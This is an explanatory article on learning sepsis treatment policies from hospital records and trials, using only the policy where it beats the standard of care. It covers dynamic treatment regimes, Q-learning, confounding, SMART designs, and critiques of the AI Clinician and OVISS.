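# Deploying learned treatment policies only where they beat the standard of care

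## Treatment policies, the standard of care and what counts as an improvement

Septic shock is an especially deadly form of sepsis, the organ damage that some infections cause, in which the circulation fails. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026) puts the yearly toll of sepsis at about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths. A patient in septic shock has too little blood pressure to keep the organs supplied. Clinicians raise it mainly by giving fluid into a vein or a vasopressor, a drug that narrows the blood vessels. Too much fluid can harm the kidneys and lengthen the time a patient spends on a ventilator, and high doses of vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm. Clinicians have to make this choice repeatedly, because an hour later the patient's blood pressure has changed and the patient has received more fluid.

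A learned treatment policy is a rule for choosing treatments that a computer has fitted to records of past patients. Researchers have built several for sepsis, including the AI Clinician. One cautious approach is to follow such a policy only in the conditions where there is good evidence that it does better than present care, and to leave every other decision to clinicians. This approach first requires defining some terms, especially "present care".

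### Patient state, policy, value and deferral

Suppose a 70-year-old woman came into hospital three hours ago with septic shock. She has had two litres of fluid and is on a rising dose of norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, but her blood pressure is still low. Her patient state is the information from that description that a rule uses to choose her next treatment. In hospital data, the state is a row of numbers. *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* describes it as a snapshot of a patient's data over a set interval, and calls the whole sequence of snapshots and decisions in one stay a trajectory.

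Munroe, Weinstein and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding How Clinicians Personalize Fluid and Vasopressor Decisions in Early Sepsis Management*, surveyed 550 American critical care clinicians. When choosing between more fluid and a vasopressor, they relied more on the volume of fluid already given than on the patient's breathing or the trend in lactate, a blood marker of poorly supplied tissue. A patient state that left out past fluid would therefore group together patients whom clinicians have reason to treat differently.

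A treatment policy maps each state to a treatment. The pattern in clinicians' recorded decisions is also a policy, which researchers call the behaviour policy. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* sorts such decisions into 25 combinations of fluid dose and vasopressor dose. In its data, clinicians gave neither treatment about 25% of the time and no vasopressor about 85% of the time.

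The value of a policy is the average outcome expected if clinicians followed it. If the outcome is survival to day 28, a value of 80% means that 80 in 100 patients would be expected to be alive on that day. Value covers the whole course of treatment, so a dose that raises blood pressure within minutes still lowers the value if it causes more deaths later.

A policy doesn't have to recommend a treatment every time. *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026) develops methods for choosing treatments from data, and its policy defers to a human expert when several treatments are statistically indistinguishable or when uncertainty is high. Deferring is different from advising clinicians to do nothing, because the woman still gets more fluid, more norepinephrine or whatever else her clinicians think right. A combined policy uses the learned policy in some states and defers in the others.

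### Three meanings of "standard of care"

"Standard of care" can mean the care a guideline panel recommends, the care clinicians actually give, or the care a court would hold a clinician to. A learned policy can be better than one of these and worse than another.

For sepsis, the guidelines come from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, which the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM) and its European counterpart fund. The 2026 edition, SCCM's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines*, has 129 statements. The panel suggests giving at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram in the first three hours, or about two litres for a 70-kilogram patient, and then vasopressors if blood pressure stays low. It recommends norepinephrine as the first vasopressor and an initial target of 65 mm Hg for mean arterial pressure.

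After those first hours, the guidance is less specific. For a patient whose circulation is still poor, the panel suggests either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid. For a patient who needs increasing doses of norepinephrine, it suggests adding vasopressin, a different vasopressor, but doesn't specify the norepinephrine dose at which to add it. Prescott and colleagues use "recommend" for a strong recommendation, which should apply to nearly all patients in the situation, and "suggest" for a conditional one, where the right choice may vary with the patient's values, the clinical circumstances and the available resources.

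At this point, the guidelines give no single treatment for the woman on a rising dose of norepinephrine that a learned policy could be compared with. The panel reported that 85.1% of its members add vasopressin in such patients, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute, with the middle half of their answers between 0.2 and 0.5. Prescott and colleagues compare this with an observational study in which the median dose for starting vasopressin was 0.20 under a learned model and 0.37 among the treating clinicians. They also warn that statements about the panel's practice are not guidance.

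Clinicians depart even from rules that name a dose. One intensive care unit had its own protocol, which was to start vasopressin once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute and withhold it below that dose. In *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (November 2026), de Nadal looked back at 155 adults with septic shock from 2023 and found that clinicians had followed the protocol for 98 of them (63.2%). The study's percentages imply that, of the other 57, 19 got vasopressin early and 38 did not get it even though their norepinephrine dose had passed the threshold.

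This is one small unit, and its protocol was based on the 2021 international guidelines. The protocol was stricter than the guidelines of either year, so a clinician who started vasopressin at 0.15 broke the protocol without contradicting the guidelines.

Care departs from written guidelines in other hospitals too. Ohbe, Yamakawa and colleagues measured adherence to 26 sepsis recommendations in the records of 213,099 patients at 791 Japanese hospitals (*Impact of the Japanese clinical practice guidelines for management of sepsis*, 2025). Adherence ranged from 0.5% to 98.7%, depending on the recommendation. A new national guideline published in 2020 changed most of these rates by less than three percentage points, and hospitals differed from one another as much as before. But only two of the 26 were strong recommendations, so much of the non-adherence may have been legitimate judgement.

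In law, the standard of care has yet another meaning. It is a test of one clinician's conduct, so it doesn't provide a death rate for a policy to beat. American courts traditionally measured a doctor's conduct against the custom of the profession. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (Aaron, Robertson and King, 2025) describes how the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers and judges whose legal summaries courts often follow, moved away from custom in 2024. The institute's new standard is the skill and knowledge that similar clinicians regard as competent in comparable circumstances, and a jury may sometimes find that customary practice falls short of it. Many courts will keep relying heavily on prevailing practice for now.

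The natural baseline for a claim of improvement is observed practice in the hospitals that would use the policy, since that is the care their patients would otherwise get. But a comparison with observed practice alone cannot show whether a policy recommends something new or only enforces what the unit had already decided to do. Suppose a unit's protocol is sound and its clinicians follow it in 63% of cases. A learned policy that merely reproduced the protocol would beat observed practice, and a printed reminder at the bedside might too.

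### Better on average and better in a given state

In this invented example, a hospital treats 1,000 patients, each in state A, B or C. Standard care here means what the hospital's clinicians now do. The combined policy follows the learned policy in state B and standard care in states A and C.

| State | Patients | Deaths, standard care | Deaths, learned policy | Deaths, combined policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
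| A | 600 | 60 (10%) | 60 (10%) | 60 |
| B | 300 | 90 (30%) | 72 (24%) | 72 |
| C | 100 | 50 (50%) | 60 (60%) | 50 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 192 | 182 |

On average, the learned policy saves eight more lives per 1,000 patients than the standard of care, raising the value, measured as survival, from 80.0% to 80.8%. This is the net effect of saving 18 lives in state B and losing ten in state C. The combined policy saves the 18 without losing the ten, so its value is 81.8%. In state A, the learned policy does not change the number of deaths, so there is no reason to take the decision away from clinicians.

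An average also depends on the mix of patients. Suppose a second invented hospital has 600 patients in state A, 200 in B and 200 in C, and each policy has the same death rate in each state as before. Standard care now leads to 220 deaths and the learned policy to 228, so the learned policy does harm here even though it was an improvement at the first hospital. The combined policy still leads to the fewest deaths, at 208.

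Vasopressin itself may follow a similar pattern. Prescott and colleagues include one multicentre trial of adding it to norepinephrine. Mortality did not clearly differ overall, but a subgroup analysis suggested a benefit in patients with less severe shock.

### What it takes to show a difference

The table gives true death rates, which are unknown in practice. A study estimates them from a sample of patients, and the rate in a sample can differ from the true rate by chance. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate that indicates how large this difference is likely to be. If a study were repeated many times, about 95 in every 100 of the 95% intervals would contain the true rate.

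Suppose a trial treated 300 state B patients in each of the two ways and found the rates in the table, 30% and 24%. The 95% interval for the six-point difference would run from about one point of harm to 13 points of benefit. Because that interval includes harm, the trial would not have shown that the learned policy is better in state B. A trial would need about 860 state B patients in each group to have an 80% chance of showing it. If state B makes up 30% of admissions, the hospitals would need about 5,700 admissions to find them. In state C, a trial with 100 patients in each group would not establish the ten-point harm either. Testing a policy in a single state therefore takes many patients, and the rarer the state, the more admissions are needed to find them.

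Randomisation assigns treatments by chance, so the groups don't differ systematically beforehand. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomises whole hospitals. In 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho, the researchers compared adding vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose (0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute) with adding it at a high one (0.4). Both strategies are within usual American practice. A computer randomly picked each hospital's strategy for its first month, and the hospital switched strategies every month after that. A patient's assigned strategy therefore depended on where and when treatment began, not on how ill the patient was.

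Learned policies come from hospital records, which have no such protection. In the vasopressin study by de Nadal, 30.6% of the patients whose care followed the protocol died in hospital, against 52.6% of the rest. After adjustment for organ failure, heart disease and other measured factors, the odds of death were still 2.27 times as high when clinicians departed from the protocol (95% interval 1.08 to 4.85). But a clinician may depart from a protocol because the patient is unusual or already dying, and then the patient's condition explains both the departure and the death. De Nadal says that the study cannot rule out this confounding, so it would be rash to conclude that the protocol saves lives.

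The same doubt applies to the American quality measure for sepsis, a bundle of treatments that hospitals must deliver on time. Patients who get the full bundle die less often, but *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation* reports that the link weakens, and in some analyses disappears, once researchers adjust for how complicated the other patients were. Researchers can adjust only for what somebody recorded, so unmeasured confounding remains. A confidence interval doesn't include this confounding, because it accounts only for chance. More data of the same kind would narrow the interval without removing the bias.

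Records can also contain too few examples to evaluate a policy. Evaluation requires overlap, meaning that some similar patients in the data received the treatment the policy recommends. For example, in the 155-patient study, the evidence for a policy that starts vasopressin below 0.25 would come from the roughly 19 patients who got the drug that early. Without them, any estimate of the policy's value would be a guess based on other kinds of patients. Disagreement among clinicians therefore helps the analyst by creating overlap, at least when it comes from habit or local rules. When it comes from something a doctor saw in the patient but did not record, it creates confounding as well as overlap.

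### The proposal

The proposed combined policy uses the learned policy only in states with a certificate, which is a statistical guarantee, under stated assumptions, that a policy is no worse than a baseline. In the invented state A, the learned policy would meet this standard without saving any more patients than the baseline. Whether that is good enough depends on what else the policy offers, such as lower cost or less work for staff.

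States A, B and C were given, but in practice the states have to be found. Real patient records can be divided into groups in thousands of ways, and a search through them will turn up groups in which the learned policy looks good by chance. Records are plentiful but confounded, while trials avoid confounding but are seldom large enough to test the policy in each state separately. It is not obvious how far evidence from records should substitute for evidence from trials.

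The invented figures give each patient one state and one decision, but the woman with septic shock will pass through many states, and each treatment affects which comes next. Suppose the learned policy starts vasopressin early while she is in state B, and an hour later she moves into state C, where the policy defers to her clinicians. They take over a patient who has had less fluid and more vasopressor than they would have given. The 50% death rate for state C under standard care came from patients whom clinicians had treated from the start, so it may not apply to her.

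## Dynamic treatment regimes: rules that adapt to the patient

When a learned policy and a patient's clinicians take turns making decisions, the effect of each decision depends on those before and after it. Statisticians have worked on this problem since the 1980s. They call a treatment policy applied over several stages of care a dynamic treatment regime. It has one rule for each decision, and each rule can use everything the clinicians know about the patient by then, including earlier treatments and the patient's response to them.

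*Optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (Murphy, 2003) uses an example from Fast Track, a programme to prevent conduct disorder in children at risk. At the end of each semester, a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning, with low scores meaning greater need. Families scoring 8 or less got 16 home visits the next semester, families scoring 9 to 16 got eight, and the rest got four. The team thought that too many visits might make families dependent or lead them to drop out, so it did not give everyone 16. It had very little guidance on setting such cut-offs, and Murphy aimed to estimate good ones from data.

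### Potential outcomes over two stages

Suppose clinicians treat a patient in septic shock twice, six hours apart, first with treatment a₁ and then with a₂. Her potential outcome Y(a₁, a₂) is 1 if she would survive to day 28 under that pair of treatments and 0 if she would not. Her state after six hours, S₂(a₁), is also a potential outcome because it depends on the first treatment. With two options at each stage, she has four potential final outcomes, and her record can show only one of them.

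A regime d consists of a rule d₁, which determines a₁ based on her initial state, and a rule d₂, which determines a₂ based on her initial state, her first treatment and her state after six hours. Y(d) is her outcome if clinicians follow both rules. The value of the regime is the average of Y(d) over all patients, and the optimal regime is the one with the highest value.

The following records come from an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, all in the same initial state. Clinicians first gave more fluid or added vasopressin. If blood pressure was still low after six hours, they gave fluid or raised the dose of norepinephrine.

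| First treatment | Pressure after six hours | Second treatment | Patients | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid | Restored | None | 480 | 432 (90%) |
| Fluid | Still low | Fluid | 80 | 40 (50%) |
| Fluid | Still low | More norepinephrine | 240 | 132 (55%) |
| Vasopressin | Restored | None | 100 | 90 (90%) |
| Vasopressin | Still low | Fluid | 20 | 14 (70%) |
| Vasopressin | Still low | More norepinephrine | 80 | 40 (50%) |

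In total, 748 patients survived, so the value of the standard of care, meaning this hospital's observed practice, is 74.8%.

### Three conditions for using the records

Consistency means that a patient's recorded outcome is her potential outcome under the treatments she received. *As Good as it Gets* (2026) points out that this requires defining each treatment precisely enough that all versions under one label are equivalent. If "vasopressin" in the table covers both a helpful dose and a harmful one, its survival rates mix the results of both, and a hospital that uses only one will get different results.

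No unmeasured confounding means that, at every stage, the choice of treatment is unrelated to potential outcomes among patients with the same recorded history. Of the 100 patients whose blood pressure stayed low after vasopressin, the 20 who got fluid did better than the 80 who got more norepinephrine. Suppose clinicians withheld fluid from patients who already had fluid in their lungs, but did not record this. The 20 would then have been healthier to begin with, and the fluid they got may have done nothing. Murphy notes that an unmeasured factor is harmless if it influences the choice of treatment only through what is recorded, as when an unknown illness lowers blood pressure and clinicians respond only to the recorded pressure.

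Measured factors can bias the comparison too. Blood pressure after six hours influences the second treatment, so an analyst has to adjust for it, but it is also a result of the first treatment. *Causal inference using observational intensive care unit data*, a scoping review from 2023, calls this treatment-affected time-varying confounding. In the table, survival among patients with restored pressure is 90% whichever treatment came first. Comparing only those patients would hide that fluid restored pressure in 60% of cases and vasopressin in 50%. The analyst has to average survival over the pressures that each first treatment produces.

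The third condition is overlap, which also has to hold at every stage. If all 100 patients with low pressure after vasopressin had received norepinephrine, the records would contain no information about giving them fluid. Murphy therefore searches only among regimes whose treatments can occur in the data. A statistical model can extrapolate from other patients, but the answer then depends on the form the analyst assumed for the model.

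Overlap shrinks with every stage. If half of patients receive the recommended treatment at each decision, only about one in 1,000 will have followed a regime through ten decisions. Methods that give extra weight to those patients, such as importance sampling, soon rely on few patients.

### Q-learning, from the last decision to the first

Q-learning estimates the optimal regime by working backwards. The Q stands for the quality of a treatment, meaning the average outcome if a patient with a given history gets that treatment now and the best available treatment at every later stage. For two stages, with h₁ and h₂ for the patient's history before each decision, the calculation is:

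Q₂(h₂, a₂) = average of Y among patients with history h₂ and treatment a₂

V₂(h₂) = the larger of the Q₂ values for that history

Q₁(h₁, a₁) = average of V₂ among patients with history h₁ and treatment a₁

We assume that the three conditions hold in the invented hospital and, for now, that the survival rates are exact. The calculation starts with the patients whose pressure is still low after six hours. If they had fluid first, more norepinephrine gives 55% survival and more fluid gives 50%, so the best choice is norepinephrine and V₂ is 55%. If they had vasopressin first, fluid gives 70% and norepinephrine gives 50%, so the best choice is fluid and V₂ is 70%.

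The first decision then uses these best values instead of what happened on average:

Fluid first: 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 55% = 76%

Vasopressin first: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 70% = 80%

The optimal regime is to add vasopressin and then give fluid if the pressure stays low. Its value is 80%, 5.2 points above observed practice.

Real patient states contain continuous measurements, so analysts fit regressions instead of reading rates from a table. Wang and Tom (2026), in *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, simulated 500 people with one measurement before each of two decisions. Their second-stage regression estimated the effect of treatment as 479.88 minus 1.54 times the measurement, so the estimated rule is to treat anyone whose measurement is below about 312. They then replaced each person's outcome with the model's prediction under that rule and fitted the first-stage regression to these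 predictions, which gave a cut-off of about 204. The average outcome was 999 in the data, and the predicted average was 1,059 with the second decision optimised and 1,114 with both optimised.

Those gains depend on how accurate the regressions are. Wang and Tom show that even if a straight line describes the last stage perfectly, choosing the better of two treatments there puts a bend in the relationship at the stage before. A straight line fitted to that earlier stage can give the wrong rule, however many patients the records contain.

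### Why choosing each treatment separately can fail

Someone who judged the first treatment by blood pressure after six hours would choose fluid, which restored it more often. Comparing final survival would lead to the same mistake, because 75.5% of patients survived after starting with fluid and 72% after starting with vasopressin. Vasopressin is the better first treatment only if patients whose pressure stays low are then given fluid, and the hospital's clinicians gave it to just 20 of the 100 patients whose pressure stayed low after vasopressin.

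Murphy (2005), in *An experimental design for the development of adaptive treatment strategies*, describes a similar delayed effect in the treatment of alcohol dependence. Patients start with either a drug or cognitive behavioural therapy. Suppose the same proportion respond to each, but therapy also teaches people how to use counselling. Later telephone counselling then helps those who had therapy and does little for those who had the drug. Therapy could be the better start even though the first-stage response rates are the same.

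In Murphy's other example, half of the patients live in a chaotic environment and half in a structured one, and nobody records which. Patients who don't respond to the first treatment can either step up to a more intensive combination or switch treatments. Stepping up works better than switching in a structured environment (30% of days abstinent against 20%) and worse in a chaotic one (10% against 15%). These figures are the same whichever treatment came first.

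The drug fails in 30% of both groups, so its non-responders are an even mix. Therapy fails in 10% of the structured group and 50% of the chaotic group, so five in six of its non-responders have chaotic lives. The best second step therefore differs:

| First treatment that failed | Days abstinent after switching | Days abstinent after stepping up |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 17.5% | 20% |
| Therapy | 15.8% | 13.3% |

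A researcher who tested second treatments only in people for whom the drug had failed would recommend stepping up, which would be the wrong advice after therapy. In intensive care, patients who are still in shock after different first treatments may also differ in unrecorded ways. Murphy therefore wants data on every sequence of treatments and doubts that researchers can in general assemble a regime from separate trials of each stage.

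### Blips, regrets and departures from standard care

Robins (2004), in *Optimal Structural Nested Models for Optimal Sequential Decisions*, used a quantity called a blip, the difference in average outcome between giving a treatment at one stage and giving a reference treatment, among patients with the same history who all get optimal treatment afterwards. *Variable Selection in Regression-based Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2021) uses standard care as the reference, so a positive blip is the gain from departing from standard care at that one stage.

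Clinicians in the invented hospital most often give fluid first and more norepinephrine second, so those choices are the reference. Adding vasopressin at the first stage has a blip of +4 points (80% minus 76%). Giving fluid at the second stage has a blip of −5 points if the first-stage treatment was fluid and +20 points if it was vasopressin.

Murphy's 2003 paper measures each treatment against the best one instead. The regret of a treatment is the average loss from giving it rather than the optimal treatment, again with optimal treatment afterwards. It equals the blip of the optimal treatment minus the blip of the treatment given, so it is never negative. The regrets add up to the whole shortfall of observed practice. In the hospital, 800 patients each lost four points at the first decision, which comes to 32 expected deaths. At the second decision, 80 patients each lost five points and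 another 80 each lost 20, which adds four and 16 expected deaths. The total of 52 equals the difference between the 748 who survived and the 800 expected to survive under the optimal regime.

Moodie, Richardson and Stephens (2007) showed that Murphy's model is a special case of Robins's. Both let an analyst focus on the difference that treatment makes. A patient's age may strongly affect her chance of survival, but it matters to the decision only if it changes which treatment is better. *Recent advances in doubly-robust weighted ordinary least squares techniques* (2025) reviews one method that builds on this. The method requires a correct model of the blip and a correct model of either outcomes without the treatment or how clinicians chose treatments.

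The usual definition of a blip assumes optimal treatment afterwards, so it can be the wrong quantity for deciding where to depart from standard care. In the hospital, only 20 patients got fluid after vasopressin, and the 95% interval for its 20-point advantage runs from about three points of harm to 43 of benefit. A cautious policy would leave that second decision to clinicians. If they went on as before, 80% of patients at that point would get norepinephrine, and survival would be 72% after starting vasopressin, against 75.5% after starting fluid. Starting vasopressin thus loses 3.5 points if the policy defers on the second decision, though it gains four if the policy controls both. A certificate for the first decision therefore has to state what treatment will follow.

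An analyst can avoid the problem by defining the blip with usual care afterwards. That comparison is easier to estimate, because it needs no model of the best later treatment and most patients in the records received usual care. Murphy noted in a 2005 paper that the resulting rule is optimal when standard treatment is the only later option. But this approach would never find the best sequence in the table, vasopressin and then fluid. An analyst who estimates the whole optimal regime can find it, but an error about any later stage then affects the earlier decisions.

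### When two treatments are nearly equal

A policy that departs from standard care only when the blip is clearly positive has its decision boundary close to where the blip is zero. Inference is especially difficult there because Q-learning takes the larger of two estimates, and the larger one is more likely to be too high.

Suppose that the second treatments in the invented hospital make no difference, and that 60% of patients with low pressure survive whatever they get. The survival rates in the records will still differ by chance. With 20 and 80 patients in the two groups after vasopressin, the higher survival rate will overstate the true rate by about 4.9 points on average. After fluid, with 80 and 240 patients, it will overstate it by about 2.5. Half of the vasopressin patients and 40% of the fluid patients reach this decision, so the errors add about 2.4 points to the estimated value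 of starting with vasopressin and 1.0 to the estimated value of starting with fluid. Chance alone gives vasopressin a lead of 1.4 points because fewer patients received it.

More data reduce this bias, but they narrow the confidence interval at the same rate, so the bias remains just as large relative to the interval. The usual confidence interval formulas assume that the estimate changes smoothly with the data. But the gain from being able to choose a treatment has a sharp corner where the treatment's blip is zero, because the gain is zero for negative blips and equals the blip for positive ones. Statisticians call this problem non-regularity. Robins called cases in which some share of patients has a blip of exactly zero "exceptional laws", and blips close to zero cause similar trouble in samples of ordinary size.

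Choosing the wrong one of two nearly equal treatments makes little difference to the patient at that decision. The greater danger is that a 95% interval may contain the true value less than 95% of the time. Deferral removes part of this problem because, in a deferred state, the analyst uses the average outcome under usual care instead of picking the larger estimate. But if the analyst uses the same records to choose where the policy acts and to estimate its gain, they may still pick states where the policy looks good by chance.

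### Trials that randomise patients more than once

In a 2005 paper, Murphy proposed collecting data for regimes with a sequential multiple assignment randomised trial, or SMART. Researchers randomise each patient at every decision, and the options can depend on the patient's response so far. In the alcohol example, they would first randomise patients to the drug or to therapy, then randomise non-responders to switch or step up, and responders to telephone monitoring with or without counselling. Randomising at every stage rules out confounding of each choice, and researchers can ensure overlap by giving every permitted option a reasonable probability.

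*Treatment Sequencing for Childhood ADHD* (Pelham, Fabiano and colleagues, 2016) reports a SMART in 146 children aged 5 to 12 with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), who were treated for one school year. The researchers randomised each child to start with either a low dose of a stimulant drug or a low-intensity behavioural treatment, which consisted of eight group training sessions for parents and a daily report card at school. If teachers' reports showed that a child was still struggling in class, the researchers randomised the child again, either to more of the same treatment or to adding the other one.

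Starting with behavioural treatment gave better results overall. A later review, *Improving the efficacy and effectiveness of evidence-based psychosocial interventions for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, reports that the sequences starting this way reduced disruptive behaviour in class and disciplinary referrals the most, and cost less over the school year. Parents attended training much more regularly when it came first than when it followed medication. The order of the treatments therefore affected how much training families received, which separate trials of the drug and the training would not have shown.

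Randomisation makes the comparison between the two starting treatments credible, with about 73 children in each group if the split was even. There is less evidence on the second step, because even if every child had needed a second treatment, each of the four sequences would have had only about 36 children. With groups that small, a difference between success rates of 70% and 50% would have a 95% interval from about 2 percentage points of harm to 42 of benefit. An average advantage for behavioural treatment also does not show whether some children would do better starting with the drug.

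The trial did not test the trigger for changing treatment either. Only children who were struggling entered the second randomisation, so we cannot tell from the results whether teachers' reports were the best signal or whether the threshold should have been stricter. Because every child started on one of the two study treatments, the trial had no usual-care group to compare a finished regime with. Murphy regards most SMARTs as a way to develop a regime, which a separate trial then compares with standard treatment.

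## How treatment policies for sepsis were learned from hospital records

Trials that randomise patients at every decision are slow and usually small. Hospital databases already contain tens of thousands of intensive-care stays, with new measurements and treatment decisions every few hours. Computer scientists use the term offline reinforcement learning to mean learning a policy for sequential decisions from stored records, without trying it on anyone. As in Q-learning, the analyst scores each treatment by the outcome expected if good decisions follow it.

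The best-known sepsis policy learned from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluid and vasopressor. A later policy, OVISS, covers only the decision to start vasopressin.

### The AI Clinician

Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a treatment policy for sepsis, in 2018. They used 17,083 sepsis admissions from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from a Boston teaching hospital. They fitted the policy to 80% of these admissions and used the other 20% to choose among versions of it. They left out patients from whom clinicians had withdrawn treatment, because the policy would have learned from those decisions as if the clinicians were still trying to keep the patient alive.

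For each admission, the team divided up to 72 hours of data around the onset of sepsis into four-hour blocks. Each block became a row of 48 numbers covering vital signs, laboratory results, earlier illnesses and the treatment received so far. If a block included several heart rate readings, the row contained their average.

A clustering algorithm then sorted the rows into 750 groups of similar rows. Each group became a patient state, and death and discharge were two more. The woman on a rising dose of norepinephrine would belong to the group her last four hours most resembled, and the policy would recommend the same treatment for everyone in that group. In the model, a patient's prospects depend only on her current state, so her history matters only as far as the 48 numbers reflect it.

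The team divided fluid doses into five levels, one for no fluid and four for ranges that each contained a quarter of the doses clinicians had given. They did the same for vasopressors, which made 25 combinations. The highest levels were more than 530 millilitres of fluid in four hours and more than 0.45 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute.

The only reward came at the end, and was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. The model reduced this reward by 1% for each block between a decision and the outcome.

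To illustrate the calculation with an invented example, suppose clinicians treated patients in one state with a moderate vasopressor dose and little fluid in 40 cases. The patient then moved to a state with a value of 80 in 28 of those cases and to a state with a value of 20 in the other 12. In another 60 cases, clinicians gave a lot of fluid and no vasopressor, and the patients split evenly between the same two states.

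Moderate vasopressor: 0.99 × (0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 20) = 61.4

Fluid only: 0.99 × (0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 20) = 49.5

The policy would choose the vasopressor. But the values of 80 and 20 depend on the treatments the policy chooses in those states. The team used policy iteration to calculate the values. Patients in intensive care can return to a state they were in before, so the team could not work backwards from a last decision. Policy iteration starts with a random policy, calculates the value of every state under that policy, and switches each state to its highest-scoring treatment. It repeats the last two steps until the policy stops changing.

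With 750 states and 25 treatments, the team had 18,750 combinations to score. The training records contained at most about 246,000 blocks, or 13 per combination on average, and far fewer for unusual treatments. The team therefore discarded any transition between states that occurred fewer than five times, and let the policy choose only among treatments that clinicians had given fairly often in that state. This basic check for overlap is lenient, because if three of five patients survived, the 95% interval for the survival rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

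The team built 500 versions of the model from different clusterings and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on its value. They then tested it on 79,073 admissions to other American intensive care units, using death in hospital as the outcome because those records did not include 90-day survival.

Their central claim was that the AI Clinician's choices had a reliably higher value, on average, than human clinicians' choices. In the test records, the median estimates were 84.5 for the policy and 56.9 for clinicians. Even without the discount, a value of 84.5 would mean that fewer than 8% of patients died, when 16.4% actually did. Halving deaths from sepsis would be extraordinary, so the size of the estimate is a reason to doubt the method that produced it.

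On average, the policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than clinicians gave. Clinicians gave the test patients vasopressors 17% of the time, and the policy would have given them 30% of the time. When a clinician's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended dose, the clinician's was lower in 75% of cases.

Patients whose doses matched the policy's recommendations had the lowest mortality, and mortality rose as doses moved further from them in either direction. This would happen if the policy were right, but also if patients who needed far more of a drug than others in the same state were sicker than the 48 numbers showed.

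### OVISS

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied the narrower question of whether clinicians should start vasopressin in the next hour for a patient already on norepinephrine. This is the observational study that Prescott and colleagues compared with their own panel's practice.

The team derived its rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. Each patient's record began an hour after the onset of shock and ran for up to 120 hours. For each hour, the model used 14 changing measurements, such as lactate and the norepinephrine dose, along with fixed facts such as age. Its only options were to start vasopressin or not, so the rule does not cover the dose or when to stop.

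The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, mean arterial pressure, norepinephrine dose and the SOFA score, a 24-point measure of organ failure. The model therefore got feedback during the stay, which makes learning easier when there are only a few thousand patients. But vasopressin raises blood pressure and lets clinicians reduce norepinephrine, so a rule that starts it early can earn a higher reward even if no more patients survive. The researchers checked each component separately, and the estimated reward for mortality was also higher under the rule.

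They then applied the rule to 10,217 patients from three other sources: MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III; eICU, which covers hospitals across the United States; and the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC). Clinicians had started vasopressin in 31% of these patients, and under the rule, 87% would have received it. Doses in the table are in micrograms per kilogram per minute.

| Source | Patients | Started by clinicians | Started under the rule | Median norepinephrine dose at start, clinicians | Median norepinephrine dose at start, rule |
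|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-IV | 3,056 | 1,485 | 2,649 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| eICU | 910 | 179 | 813 | 0.68 | 0.35 |
| UPMC | 6,251 | 1,522 | 5,422 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All | 10,217 | 3,186 | 8,884 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

The clinicians' median dose of 0.37 covers only the 3,186 patients who got the drug, while the rule's median of 0.20 also includes thousands of patients who never got it. The gap between the medians therefore reflects both who would be treated and when.

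Kalimouttou and colleagues compared hours in which the clinician's action matched the rule with hours in which it did not, weighting the data so that the two groups were similar on the recorded factors. The odds of death at each time point were 19% lower when the action matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). An hour also counted as a match if the rule and the clinician both withheld vasopressin. Among 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin and clinicians gave it at some point, only 338 (14%) got it in the hour the rule would have chosen.

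### How well OVISS dealt with confounding

The researchers made three checks for confounding. The first was an E-value of 1.46, which means that an unrecorded factor linked to both agreement with the rule and death by risk ratios of 1.46 could explain the whole association. By the same formula, ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect. The model had no information on where the infection was or how quickly clinicians removed its source, for example by draining an abscess, and either factor could plausibly have links that strong.

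When the team also added characteristics of the hospital and the intensive care unit to the analysis, the odds ratio at UPMC was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. The estimate still favours the rule, but the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect.

The remaining check was for associations that should not exist. Agreement with the rule was not clearly linked to whether a patient died in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered hour (odds ratio 1.17, interval 0.94 to 1.44). That is reassuring about errors in the analysis, but it is weak evidence about severity of illness, because a sicker patient is no more likely to die in an odd hour than in an even one. A more informative finding was that agreement with an arbitrary rule, to start vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, was not associated with lower mortality (1.10, interval 0.94 to 1.30).

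The result also depended on the researchers' modeling choices. The association was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward the same weight. When they discounted later rewards by 5% per hour instead of 1%, the odds ratio was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The published interval of 0.73 to 0.91 does not account for these choices, so it understates the uncertainty.

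Kalimouttou and colleagues say the learned rules would need randomised trials before being used at the bedside. Trials such as ARISE FLUIDS and VASSPR test related strategies, but not the rules themselves.

### Twenty-five treatments or one, and no deferral

A rule about one drug has practical advantages over a policy that sets two doses every four hours. It has two options instead of 25, so there are more records of each. Clinicians can check its advice more easily, and researchers can test earlier vasopressin in a trial without adopting the whole model. But OVISS doesn't set the fluid dose, so unlike the AI Clinician, it can't help clinicians decide how to balance fluid against vasopressor, which is the choice they face in early shock.

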